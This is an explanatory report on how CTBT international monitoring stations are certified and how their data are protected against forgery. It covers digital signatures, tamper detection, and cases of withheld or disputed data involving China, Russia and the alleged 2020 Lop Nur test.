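Sandia can test a seismometer by placing it beside a calibrated one. Both record the same ground movement, so a difference between their recordings reveals an error in the new one. Engineers can also measure the noise of two identical seismometers by placing them side by side, because the noise differs between them while the ground movement does not. To test a digitizer, they feed in a known voltage and check the number that comes out. They then replace the sensor with a resistor, so anything the digitizer still records is its own noise. They check its timestamps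 against a signal synchronised with satellite clocks.

A station can perform poorly even if its components are good, so the next stage is to run all the equipment together. Some stations must operate for at least three months before certification while Sandia checks the data for gaps, spikes and interruptions. Changing the equipment during this period may delay the evaluation.

Sandia then holds a rehearsal. Its staff compare the diagrams with the actual wiring, interrupt the power, restart the computers and cut off the satellite time signal. They check that the station stores data when communications fail and sends them later, and that it can sign its data and recognise genuine commands. The operator corrects any faults before the secretariat's certification team arrives.

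The secretariat's team receives the documents in advance, questions the operator and chooses which tests to see. Afterwards it sends the United States a list of issues, which can include changes required before certification, strong recommendations, requests for more information and corrections to the documents. Discussion continues until the team is satisfied. The team then makes a recommendation to a separate Certification Group within the secretariat, which decides on certification.

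The examination is thorough, but much of the evidence comes from the host. A host-government weapons laboratory tests the components, compiles the file and leads the host's delegation during the visit. The secretariat's best chance to catch a misleading file is its own visit, which has already been rehearsed at the station. The team is also supposed to certify stations that "substantially meet" the minimum requirements, which leaves room for judgement.

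The first certifications came in 2000, and the number of certified facilities reached 300 in 2019. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* describes the remaining facilities as the most difficult logistically and politically. By the end of 2025 the total was only 307. The secretariat certified one new station that year, an infrasound station in China. Another infrasound station, at the American Palmer Station in Antarctica, was installed in February 2026 but still awaited certification, according to CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*.

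### Replacing the equipment

Certification has no fixed expiry date, but a change that significantly affects a station's response, detection capability or data can trigger a "revalidation", a review of whether the station should keep its certificate. A board in the secretariat decides whether a change requires revalidation. If it does, the engineers document the new equipment and its tests in a standard report, which the Certification Group reviews.

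The radionuclide station at Longyearbyen, on Svalbard, has been through most of these stages. It was certified to measure particles in 2003 and to measure xenon in 2012, and the secretariat revalidated it in 2025. Nine other stations and a xenon system in Brazil also passed revalidation that year. CTBT hosts replace old instruments much more easily than Open Skies members replaced film cameras, because the performance requirements for the new ones are already set.

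Between these reviews, operators help the secretariat calibrate seismic and infrasound stations every year. Radionuclide laboratories also analyse test samples every year so that the secretariat can compare their results. Specialists at a 2025 conference still identified gaps in methods for calibrating instruments on site and tracing the results to international measurement standards.

Certified stations do not always keep meeting the requirements. CTBTO reports that in 2024 primary seismic stations supplied an average of 87.8 per cent of their data and hydroacoustic stations 84.5 per cent, while the requirement for both was 98 per cent. Infrasound stations nearly met the same requirement, at 97.5 per cent, and particle stations slightly exceeded theirs of 95 per cent. These averages don't show how many stations fell short, and a single long breakdown can pull down the figure for the small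 hydroacoustic network. Even so, a certificate is better evidence of what a station could do when the secretariat examined it than of how well it works today. CTBTO (2024) lists failure to meet the minimum requirements among the reasons for upgrading infrasound stations.

### The secretariat as certifier

A single state can block an Open Skies aircraft, but the CTBT procedure gives no state an equivalent power. The signatories agree on the requirements, and the secretariat then decides whether each station meets them. CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified* announced the certification of a seismic station 45 kilometres north-west of Tehran in the same batch as stations in Spain and the United States. Neither Iran nor the United States had to approve the other's stations.

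This arrangement makes such a large network manageable. Open Skies members gather dozens of foreign experts to certify each type of aircraft, and doing the same at hundreds of remote stations would have been far too expensive. The arrangement also prevents a rival government from blocking a station's certification over an unrelated dispute by refusing to sign, although governments can still argue over budgets and technical standards, and a host can delay its own station.

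In return, other states have to trust people they did not choose and tests they did not watch. In July 2025 the secretariat's 340 staff came from 92 countries, which makes it hard for any one government to control the results. The secretariat is less independent of the stations themselves, because it pays for most of them, supervises their construction and then certifies them, and its success depends partly on finishing the network. A team that has spent years helping to build a station has less reason to look for faults than a Russian analyst examining an American camera or an American analyst examining a Russian one.

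The original certification rules, CTBTO's *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999), were four pages long and had limited distribution, although much longer manuals set out the technical requirements. A government outside the process had to rely on the secretariat to apply the rules consistently.

The best check on the secretariat is the overlap between stations. If a certified seismometer is too insensitive or its clock is wrong, analysts in other countries can notice when its recordings of large earthquakes disagree with those from neighbouring stations. They cannot check physical security this way. Other states have to rely on the secretariat's inspectors, who tested the sensor on the vault door on the day of their visit, to know whether it detects an intruder.

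## How CTBT station data are protected against forgery

The host's staff run an operating CTBT station without foreign observers, and its readings cross the host's territory on their way to Vienna, so the host could try to forge the data. Engineers at Sandia began working on this problem around 1970, while designing seismic stations that rival nuclear powers could bury at each other's test sites and leave unattended. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Gustavus Simmons, 1988) describes the solution Sandia had reached after almost two decades.

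Gustavus Simmons, who headed Sandia's work on cryptography, assumed that the host and the inspecting state would both cheat if they could. The host had to be able to read everything the station sent, to be sure it wasn't being used to spy. The inspecting state had to be able to detect any change to the data. A third party had to be able to settle any dispute between the two over whether a record was genuine.

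### Why a shared secret key is not enough

If the station encrypts its data with a key that only it and the inspecting state know, the inspecting state can detect any tampering, because with a suitable cipher altered data decrypt into nonsense. But the host state can't tell what information is leaving its territory.

The station could instead send its readings unencrypted and attach a short authentication code, which it calculates from the readings and the secret key. When the data arrive, the inspecting state repeats the calculation and compares the result with the attached code. The host can read everything, but it can't produce the right code for an altered reading because it doesn't have the key.

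This still leaves disputes unresolved. The inspecting state has the same key as the station, so it can produce a valid code for any reading it invents. If it publishes a record of an explosion at the host's test site, the host can call the record a forgery. A third party who checks the code can confirm only that it came from either the station or the inspecting state, so the check can't clear an honest host or refute a guilty one's denial.

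A digital signature removes the ambiguity, because only the station has the private key and everyone else can only check its signatures.

| Method | Host can read the data | Inspecting state can detect changes | Third party can settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a shared key | No | Yes | No |
| Unencrypted data with a shared-key code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unencrypted data with a digital signature | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the private key has never left the station |

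The condition in the last row is hard to meet. Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter that covers Sandia's design, notes that a government could disown a signed record by claiming that the official who generated the key had defected. Sandia therefore designed its seismic package to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. The seismometers would sit in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete, where they would probably record any attempt to dig them out. One side would build several units and the other would take some apart to check for hidden functions, much as MacArthur and colleagues later proposed for warhead detectors. Signatures also made the host fear that the other side could use them to send hidden messages out of the country.

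The 1988 solution linked two or more authentication channels, each private to one party. Each party had to trust only the part it had contributed, and a forgery would be detected unless all the parties colluded. The Red Box, a more recent American device, also combines different parties' interests, by using both secret and public keys. According to *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014), it signs the data and passes them to the host, which can review them and remove sensitive parts before forwarding them. The inspecting state can still be confident that the rest is authentic.

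Shared keys become even less practical when many states rely on the same station. If all of them used one key, any of them could forge the station's data or leak the key to the host. If each state had its own key, the station would have to attach a separate code for each of the more than 180 other CTBT signatories. At a typical 32 bytes each, the codes would add almost 6,000 bytes to every block of data, and each code would still be proof only to the state that held its key.

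In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), Draelos, who also worked at Sandia, recommended public-key authentication for multilateral agreements and advised the CTBT's designers to use it at all critical stations. Governments were still negotiating the treaty at the time. *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* (1996), another Sandia paper, noted that it was unclear whether governments agreed on the security requirements, or even on which threats the network should withstand.

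### From the sensor to the data centres

At a seismic station, readings pass from the sensor through the digitizer to software that divides each channel's data into blocks of ten seconds or a multiple of ten. According to the *CD1.1 User Manual* from Guralp Systems, a digitizer maker, a block also contains the instrument type, the amplification and a status field. The status field is based on tamper switches and monitors of the equipment's temperature and voltage.

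A separate hardware device calculates the signature from the block's hash. The device stores the private key internally and outputs only signatures. The transmitter then packs the blocks into a larger unit called a frame, which can have its own signature, and sends the frame to Vienna.

The signature protects the data only from the point of signing onwards, so the location of the signing device matters. If the device is in the digitizer, a valid signature ties the data to that instrument. At many stations, the secretariat's standard software can sign the data on a computer further along the chain, which gives a dishonest operator more places to alter the data before they are signed. Even when the digitizer signs the data, the signature doesn't protect against tampering on the cable from the sensor.

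*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes a system for signing data that an international organisation began building in 1999. The paper doesn't name the organisation, but it is almost certainly the CTBT organisation, since it monitors the air, oceans and ground worldwide for evidence that governments may dispute. The designers wanted to sign data as close to the source as possible, but this was impractical for some detectors deep underground or under the sea, where the equipment had to be small and durable.

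The data centre in Vienna checks each signature against the station's public key. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) explains that the centre does not use data with a failed signature to detect events. National data centres can run the same check themselves, so governments don't have to rely on the Vienna centre to confirm that the readings are unaltered. A signature can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a missing certificate, and the centre then loses good data.

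### A signature in small numbers

The secretariat adopted the US Digital Signature Standard for the network in 1999. Crawford and Chadwick report that several governments preferred the standard's method, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), because DSA keys can be used only to make and check signatures. Keys for RSA, the older method in Sandia's design, can also be used to encrypt data, and governments that restricted exports of encryption technology did not want to help spread it through a treaty organisation.

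In a small example of DSA, the public values are a prime p = 23, a smaller prime q = 11 that divides p − 1, and a number g = 2. The calculations keep only remainders, and "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 mod 23 repeat every 11 steps because 2^11 is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1.

The signing device chooses a private key, x = 3, and publishes the public key y = g^x mod p = 2^3 = 8. Suppose the hash of a block of data is 6. The device picks a new random number for this signature, k = 4, and calculates two numbers:

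- r = (g^k mod p) mod q = 16 mod 11 = 5
- s = (hash + x × r) / k mod q = (6 + 15) / 4 mod 11 = 8

When working with remainders after division by 11, dividing by 4 means multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. So 21 / 4 becomes 21 × 3 = 63, which leaves a remainder of 8. The signature is (5, 8).

The data centre receives the block and the signature and calculates the hash itself. It doesn't know x or k, but it can still work out the following:

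- w = 1 / s mod q = 7, because 8 × 7 = 56, which leaves a remainder of 1
- a = hash × w mod q = 42 mod 11 = 9
- b = r × w mod q = 35 mod 11 = 2
- v = (g^a × y^b mod p) mod q = (2^9 × 8^2 mod 23) mod 11 = 16 mod 11 = 5

The result equals r, so the signature is valid. The check works because the 16 in the last line is g^k, the same number that the device used to calculate r.

Suppose someone has altered the block, and its hash is now 7. Then a = 49 mod 11 = 5, and v = (2^5 × 8^2 mod 23) mod 11 = 1. This differs from r, so the check fails.

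Anyone could break this example by trying powers of 2 until one of them gave 8. In the version the CTBT network adopted, p could be up to 1,024 bits long, or about 308 decimal digits. DSA's security depended on a search for the exponent being impractical with numbers that large. The numbers r and s were each 160 bits, or 20 bytes, so the designers reserved 40 bytes for a signature in each frame.

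The random number k also has to stay secret. Someone who discovered that k was 4 could rearrange the formula for s and calculate the private key as (8 × 4 − 6) / 5 mod 11 = 3. If a device generates predictable random numbers, an attacker can therefore calculate its key without opening the device.

### Who vouches for a station's key

The data centre also has to know that the public key belongs to the station. It relies on a certificate, a file that contains the station's name and public key and is signed by a certificate authority. Anyone who controlled the authority could certify a false key and pass off invented data as the station's, so the designers didn't want to entrust any part of the system to a single person.

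They first considered threshold cryptography, which divides a key among several people so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. No practical version existed for DSA at the time. Instead, they chose software that would forward a request to the certificate authority only after several officers had approved it. Crawford and Chadwick describe the procedure for a new station:

1. A team at the station has the equipment generate a key pair and checks the result.
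2. The observers on the team send the public key to a key management centre in a message with their own signatures.
3. Officers at the centre verify those signatures and look for other evidence that the observers were at the station.
4. If enough officers approve, the certificate authority issues a certificate.
5. The data centres retrieve the certificate from a directory, along with a list of certificates that are no longer valid.

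Normally a request for a certificate includes a signature made with the new private key. The signature proves that the sender has the key, but not that the key exists only inside the signing device. A host could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, keep a copy of the private key and later use it to sign any data. The observers are there to rule this out, though they still have to trust the device that generates the key.

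Today, operators nominated by the signatory states are among those who request certificates. In April 2026, CTBTO offered them a three-day course in Austria, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, on generating key pairs and requesting and installing certificates. The agenda has no item on outside observers. If operators now carry out these steps alone, other states depend heavily on the signing device and on the officers who approve the request.

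Keys were to last at least five years. Under a preliminary plan, a station would use its current key to sign the request for a new certificate and would keep using that key until the certificate arrived. If its equipment couldn't store both keys, it would have to start using the new one immediately, and nobody could authenticate its data until the certificate was ready. The plan works well for routine replacement, but after a theft someone has to visit the station, because a thief with the old key could also sign a request for a new certificate.

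Stations also need a way to sign old data, because they store readings during a communications failure and send them later. One Guralp data module keeps a list of keys and the time each takes effect. According to Guralp Systems' *CMG-DCM User Manual*, the module compares these times with the time of the data, not the time of transmission, so it normally signs delayed readings with the key that applied when the instrument recorded them.

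### Signed commands and the radionuclide trial

The secretariat can send commands to a station, for example to calibrate an instrument or change a key. A forged command could be as harmful as forged data, because a calibration started at the right moment might interrupt the recording of an explosion. Commands therefore have signatures too, and the station must authenticate every remote command and remote session.

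A station needs an up-to-date list of the people who may command it. When Crawford and Chadwick described the system, some stations couldn't check such a list online, so a person who had lost authorisation might still have been able to command a station whose list was out of date. The designers planned to require more than one person to issue the same command but had not yet implemented this. They also limited how many stations any one person could command.

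Radionuclide stations send their results by e-mail instead of in a continuous stream. Harris, Herrington and colleagues modified an American automatic sampler to sign these messages with a plug-in card (*Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, 1999). They used S/MIME, a standard that commercial e-mail software already supported, which attaches the signature and the certificate to the message. The sampler sent signed data to a data centre, which verified them. The team then sent the sampler signed commands, including one to change the key pair, and retrieved the new public key.

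The trial showed that existing technology could meet the network's guidelines, but fitting it to all the stations was harder. About a year later, Herrington and colleagues still called authentication at the stations "problematic", partly because operators and manufacturers had not received detailed specifications. Different contractors handled different types of station, and they had to agree among themselves on a label for DSA signatures because S/MIME had no standard one.

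When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, only a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data. Users who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the extra effort, while those who didn't understand it tended to think the effort outweighed the benefit. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a 2019 poster by Miljanovic, Marty and other CTBTO staff, still described the handling of keys and certificates as a frequent source of trouble when setting up stations.

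### From DSA to elliptic curves

By then, the original signatures were out of date because researchers had found weaknesses in SHA-1, the hash function used with DSA, and 1,024-bit keys no longer left enough margin of safety. Even without the private key, a host that could construct two records with the same hash could have the device sign one and then send the other with the same signature.

The secretariat proposed a gradual move to elliptic-curve DSA. This method follows the same steps as DSA but replaces the powers of g with calculations on the points of a curve. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key gives about as much protection as a 3,072-bit DSA key. Brotz (2019) also notes in *CoCIM Data Authentication* that the method needs less computation than DSA, which is useful for small monitoring devices.

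Sandia's 2014 description of the network already listed elliptic-curve signatures. In 2018 the secretariat tested them in its standard station software at sites in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. The existing signing devices could produce these signatures after an update, but the manufacturer of the preferred model had announced in 2017 that it would stop production. The secretariat added support for a smart card, which cost 56 euros while the old device cost more than 1,000, and tested the card at a German station.

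A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key for both DSA and its elliptic-curve version. The US standards agency NIST has published standards for two signature methods designed to resist this, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA (Aslam, 2026, *Implementing PKI & Digital Signatures using PQC in ADSS Server*).

Both produce much longer signatures. The shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, while ten seconds of readings from one seismic channel, at 40 measurements a second and four bytes each, is only 1,600 bytes. Signing each ten-second block separately would more than double the data. A station could add less data by signing longer blocks or several channels together, but a single failed signature would then affect more readings.

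Certificates are easier to protect because an authority issues few of them and can use a more cumbersome method. *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (Herzinger, Heise and colleagues, 2025) proposes hash-based signatures for authorities that certify keys for virtual private networks. The proposed type has fairly short signatures and well-trusted long-term security, but the authority must never use the same one-time key twice, so it needs a reliable way to track which keys it has used. The CTBT certificate authority could use the same type of signature, although the stations would still need a method suited to constant signing.

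Shared-key codes are already resistant to quantum computers. Mukhortova and Afonin's poster *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, presented at a CTBTO conference in September 2025, suggests using them for large volumes of routine data from on-site inspections and reserving signatures for critical evidence. This makes sense for inspectors who send data to their own organisation. But at a permanent station, nobody knows in advance which minute of data will become evidence, and a shared-key code could not settle a dispute about it.

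Someone with a future quantum computer could forge a CTBT record with an old date and an apparently valid signature. Copies that data centres in several countries saved when the data first arrived would help to expose such a forgery. Unlike encrypted messages, CTBT data contain no secrets that a quantum computer could reveal.

### Tamper switches

Someone with access to a station can falsify its data before the device signs them. The equipment therefore sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects when someone opens it. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations include the switch's state in their continuous data, and radionuclide stations send a message when it changes. Staff in Vienna monitor the reports.

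Scheduled maintenance also sets off the door switches, so an alert doesn't prove that anyone has cheated. The secretariat therefore compares alerts with published maintenance plans. A host could still tamper with the equipment during a genuine repair, when everyone expects an alert. A skilled intruder might also bypass the switch before opening the door, and the signing device would then put a valid signature on a false report that the door was closed.

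Brotz describes a newer type of monitoring sensor in an enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects tampering. Whoever opens the enclosure can then no longer produce valid signatures, even if nobody is watching the alarm. But if a false alarm destroyed the key at a remote CTBT station, the station's data could not be authenticated until it had a new key and certificate. Each message also contains a number that increases by one, so a missing or repeated message can be detected.

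In a second paper from 1996, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos advised the designers to protect the sensors against tampering and to store data at the station for a short time. But stored data do not help if the host falsified the readings before they were stored.

### False readings with valid signatures

Gustavus Simmons began his 1988 paper by assuming that a trustworthy system for collecting data already existed, and that any cheating would happen afterwards, when the data were handled. Users of CTBT data cannot assume this. A valid signature doesn't show that the sensor is at its documented location, that the ground moved naturally, or that the host left the equipment alone before the data were signed. A host could, for example, feed the digitizer a recording of a quiet day.

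Sandia's buried package offered more protection than a CTBT station does because the seismometers were under concrete, both sides had sealed the equipment, and inspectors could make surprise visits. CTBT hosts need to reach their instruments for repairs. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that a host's access to monitoring equipment for its own security checks is a prime opportunity for tampering, especially if no inspector is present. A CTBT host has such opportunities throughout the station's life.

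Regular calibration can reveal a sensor that responds incorrectly, but the seismologist Horst Rademacher called it "necessary but not sufficient" for judging a station's condition, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*. A station's condition also depends on its digitizer, data transmission and surroundings. Calibration can't rule out cheating either, since a host could connect the real sensor for the test and disconnect it later.

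Analysts therefore also examine the data themselves. They look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. These checks would soon expose a host that kept replaying data from a quiet day, because the data would lack the waves from large distant earthquakes, which reach stations all over the world at predictable times. To avoid detection, the host would have to add convincing versions of earthquakes it couldn't predict, fast enough for the data to reach Vienna within the required five minutes.

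A host that is planning a nuclear test has an easier task, because it knows when the explosion will happen. It needs to hide only the few minutes in which the waves pass its station, and it can prepare the replacement data in advance. The false noise must match the real noise before and after it, and at a seismic array it must be consistent across all the sensors. The host would also need to be lucky enough that no noticeable earthquake waves arrived during those minutes.

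Even a perfect substitution of false data would not hide an explosion that stations in other countries recorded, so it would help only a host country whose test was too small for those stations to detect.

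## When a host state withholds data or a reading is disputed

A host state that wants to hide a reading can withhold it instead of forging it, leaving no signature to check. CTBT stations in both China and Russia have temporarily stopped transmitting, in circumstances different enough to warrant different interpretations.

### China's late start and the gap of 2018 and 2019

China signed the CTBT in 1996 and is due to host eleven stations and a laboratory. The data centre in Vienna began receiving data from the main Chinese stations only on 1 January 2014, according to a CTBTO release carried by Scoop (2014). Lassina Zerbo, the CTBTO's new head, had visited China the previous August, days after taking office, and obtained its agreement. He encouraged other countries "with unresolved issues regarding our stations" to do the same, but did not say what China's issues had been.

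Certification took longer still. The secretariat certified its first Chinese station, a radionuclide station in Lanzhou, in December 2016, sixteen years after the network's first certifications. CTBTO's *Four more IMS stations certified in China* (2017) lists the next four, all certified from September to December 2017: radionuclide stations in Guangzhou and Beijing, and primary seismic stations in Hailar and Lanzhou. All five stations stopped sending data in 2018.

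In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data from the monitoring stations". The charge was serious because the department also believed that China had probably carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) quotes a more ordinary explanation that a CTBTO spokeswoman gave the Wall Street Journal. She said transmission stopped when the testing and certification phase ended, and resumed in August 2019, after the organisation and the Chinese operators had agreed on contracts for the next phase.

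Kimball calls the interruption part of the normal certification process. That description is generous to China, since the last of the five certifications came in December 2017 and the contracts took until August 2019. But the organisation, which was the other party to those contracts, did not blame China. According to The Hindu, it said in April 2020 that the five stations had sent data without interruption since the end of August 2019. The next US compliance report left the charge out, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

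The lack of data from Chinese stations would have done little to hide a test in China, because other governments would not have relied on those stations for evidence against China, and stations in Kazakhstan are closer to Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, than Lanzhou is. The missing data mattered more for monitoring China's neighbours, because the Chinese stations fill what CTBTO called an important gap in regional coverage.

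China now has six certified facilities, including an infrasound station in Kunming. The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* page lists four auxiliary seismic stations as installed but not certified, another infrasound station as under construction and the laboratory as still in planning. China has not yet concluded an agreement with the organisation on the legal status of the facilities in China.

### The Russian stations in August 2019

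On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, raised radiation levels in the region. Observers suspected that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had blown up. Two days later the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov, the nearest in the network, stopped transmitting. Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", The Independent reported. Two more Russian stations stopped transmitting on 13 August, according to the ABC News article *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019).

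More than half of Russia's seven working radionuclide stations had now stopped transmitting. Zerbo published a simulation of how a radioactive plume from the explosion would have spread. The South China Morning Post pointed out that Dubna and Kirov had gone offline just before any particles were likely to reach them. Some stations were transmitting again by 20 August. That day, news reports first mentioned an interruption at Peleduy in Siberia as well.

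If each station were down 5 per cent of the time, the most that the technical requirements allow, and their faults were independent, Dubna and Kirov would both be down on about one day in 400. A fault in a shared communications link would make a joint outage much more likely, and the Russian explanation suggests something of the kind. But the same fault would also have to account for the stations that failed three days later.

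A communications failure need not destroy any readings, because stations store their data. Particle stations also keep their filters, which a laboratory in another country can measure. A host that honestly reports a communications failure can therefore support its explanation by delivering the missing data and the filters. Late data are weaker evidence than prompt data because the host has had time to alter them, but a filter is much harder to fake.

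The timing makes it fairly likely that Russia wanted to keep the readings to itself, but it doesn't make a nuclear test likely. The mixture of radioactive substances on a filter can reveal what kind of device released them, and a government has obvious reasons to hide that if the device is a secret missile. The interruption in Chinese data is weaker evidence of concealment because it lasted more than seven months, affected every certified station and followed no known event.

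### What the secretariat could demand

On 20 August the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told the news agency Interfax that Russia sent its radionuclide data voluntarily and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business. Russia had ratified the treaty, but it was not in force, so the secretariat could not compel Russia to send any data.

The secretariat could ask the operators what had gone wrong, offer technical help and tell the other member states. It could also publicize the problem. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Zerbo posted his simulation on Twitter with a message that two stations had technical problems. Within days the outage was international news, so a country that switches off its stations to avoid attention may attract more. The secretariat also has some influence through its contracts with station operators, but a local institute can't overrule its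 government, even if it wants to be paid.

After the CTBT enters into force, a member could ask another member for an explanation, either directly or through the 51-state Executive Council. It could also request an on-site inspection, which would need the votes of at least 30 council members, so no state could block one alone. According to Coxhead and Jepsen, up to 40 inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days.

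These powers would have been of limited use at Nyonoksa because the treaty bans nuclear explosions, not accidents with nuclear-powered missiles. A binding duty to transmit data would have helped more.

### Why one host cannot hide a large explosion

North Korea hosts no stations, yet the network detected all six nuclear tests the country declared between 2006 and 2017, because seismic waves from the explosions reached stations in many other countries. After the 2006 test, the network also detected radioactive gas. Coxhead and Jepsen write that this showed the value of gas measurements, which can establish that an explosion was nuclear.

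Seismologists locate an event by comparing the times at which its waves arrive at different stations. They must work out four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and the moment the event began. Four well-placed stations can supply enough arrival times, and each additional station provides a check. Suppose ten stations record an explosion and one host makes the times on its record ten seconds late. The fastest waves travel about 80 kilometres in that time, so the altered record places the explosion much further from that station than the other nine records do. The analysts will notice that the altered record doesn't fit and can leave it out.

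If the host sends nothing, the analysts still have nine records. The estimated location becomes slightly less precise, or much less precise if the missing station was the only one on its side of the explosion. To hide the event, the host would need other governments, possibly its rivals, to withhold their records too.

Overlap also protects a state against false accusations. An accuser that controlled one station could fake a signal there, but no other station would record it. According to Coxhead and Jepsen, when several stations detect an event, nobody should be able to dispute that it happened, and any disagreement will be about how to interpret the data.

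### The American allegation about June 2020

Such a disagreement arose in 2026 over a signal so small that there was little overlap to rely on. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said the Chinese army had used decoupling, setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic waves. The official text, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), also accuses China of preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons".

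Robert Floyd, the head of CTBTO, responded the same day. He said in CTBTO (2026) that the network had detected no event at that time "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, quoted his statement. CSIS had searched several databases and found no seismic event at the site that day, and its satellite images neither supported nor disproved the charge.

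WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The station was PS23, a primary seismic station at Makanchi in the CTBT network.

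Floyd then said in a second CTBTO statement that the network had detected "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the size at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, because the network can record an event without being able to identify it. But the first was easy to mistake for a finding that nothing had happened, and would have been better if it had mentioned the signals.

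The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. In some places it can identify smaller ones. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two experts at a US weapons laboratory who think that comparison with recordings of past tests may reveal new explosions of a few tons at the same site. The treaty bans explosions of any size, including those its network can't identify. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2012 that secret tests of between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its weapon designs.

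China's foreign ministry called the allegations "outright lies" in a statement to AFP. On 11 February its spokesman, Lin Jian, said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, a step President Trump had announced the previous October. In the replies that AFP and Liang quote, the ministry did not question the recording from Kazakhstan.

### One recording, several interpretations

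Everyone who examined the data found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, found it independently and published its analysis two days after Yeaw's talk. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips sideways, usually produces stronger shear waves. The compressional waves here were strong, which fits an explosion. NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can look similar, especially when the analysis depends on one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

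The German think tank SWP takes the allegation more seriously. Its *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) suggests that the first signal came from an explosion in a cavern and the second from the cavern's collapse. According to SWP, the State Department estimated the apparent yield at 10 tons. Decoupling in rock weakens the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tons. SWP considers this too large for the chemical explosions that the treaty permits and concludes that the explosion was probably nuclear, though it concedes the evidence is inconclusive.

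This argument depends on the explosion having been decoupled, because only then does the yield reach 200 tons. Without decoupling, a legal chemical explosion of about 10 tons would explain the signal equally well. Governments do set off chemical explosives underground, as the United States did on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*, 2026). The estimate of 10 tons is also uncertain, because Yeaw said in February that it was "impossible" to tell the size of the explosion from the seismic data, according to a news report reposted by Jewish World Review.

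SWP's case for decoupling therefore depends heavily on the second signal. The coordinates CTBTO published for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart, whereas an explosion and the collapse of its cavern would happen in the same place. The location error for signals this weak could be larger than that, so the coordinates don't rule out a collapse, but they don't support it.

The technical safeguards worked in this dispute. The recording came from a third country, every member state could obtain it, and neither the accuser nor the accused claimed that anyone had altered it. The parties disagreed about the physics of a faint signal, and a better digital signature or a stronger seal on the station would not have narrowed that disagreement.

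### Who decides what the data mean

Floyd did not say whether China had complied with the test ban, and the treaty gives his organisation no mandate to judge compliance. Its data centre reports around 100 events a day and marks those that look natural or otherwise harmless. Member states interpret the rest, usually through national data centres. Some of these centres only read the bulletins from Vienna, while others analyse all the raw data.

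This arrangement spares the secretariat from accusing one of its members, but favours governments with their own intelligence. The United States may know more about June 2020 than it has revealed, and SWP accepts that it may have good reasons to keep its sources secret. Other governments have to decide how far to trust the American conclusion. None had confirmed that conclusion when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared on 17 February. Shared data at least allow outsiders such as NORSAR to test part of the claim. According to SWP, the United States had not paid its 2026 contribution to the network by August, although it was using the network's data to make its case.

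An on-site inspection might have settled the question if the treaty had been in force in 2020. Inspectors could have listened for aftershocks, sampled the air for radioactive gas and drilled into a suspected cavity. But they would have needed a better location, because the largest permitted search area is 1,000 square kilometres. A square of that size is about 32 kilometres across and couldn't contain both of CTBTO's locations. The United States didn't make its accusation until more than five years later, long after any aftershocks would have ended.

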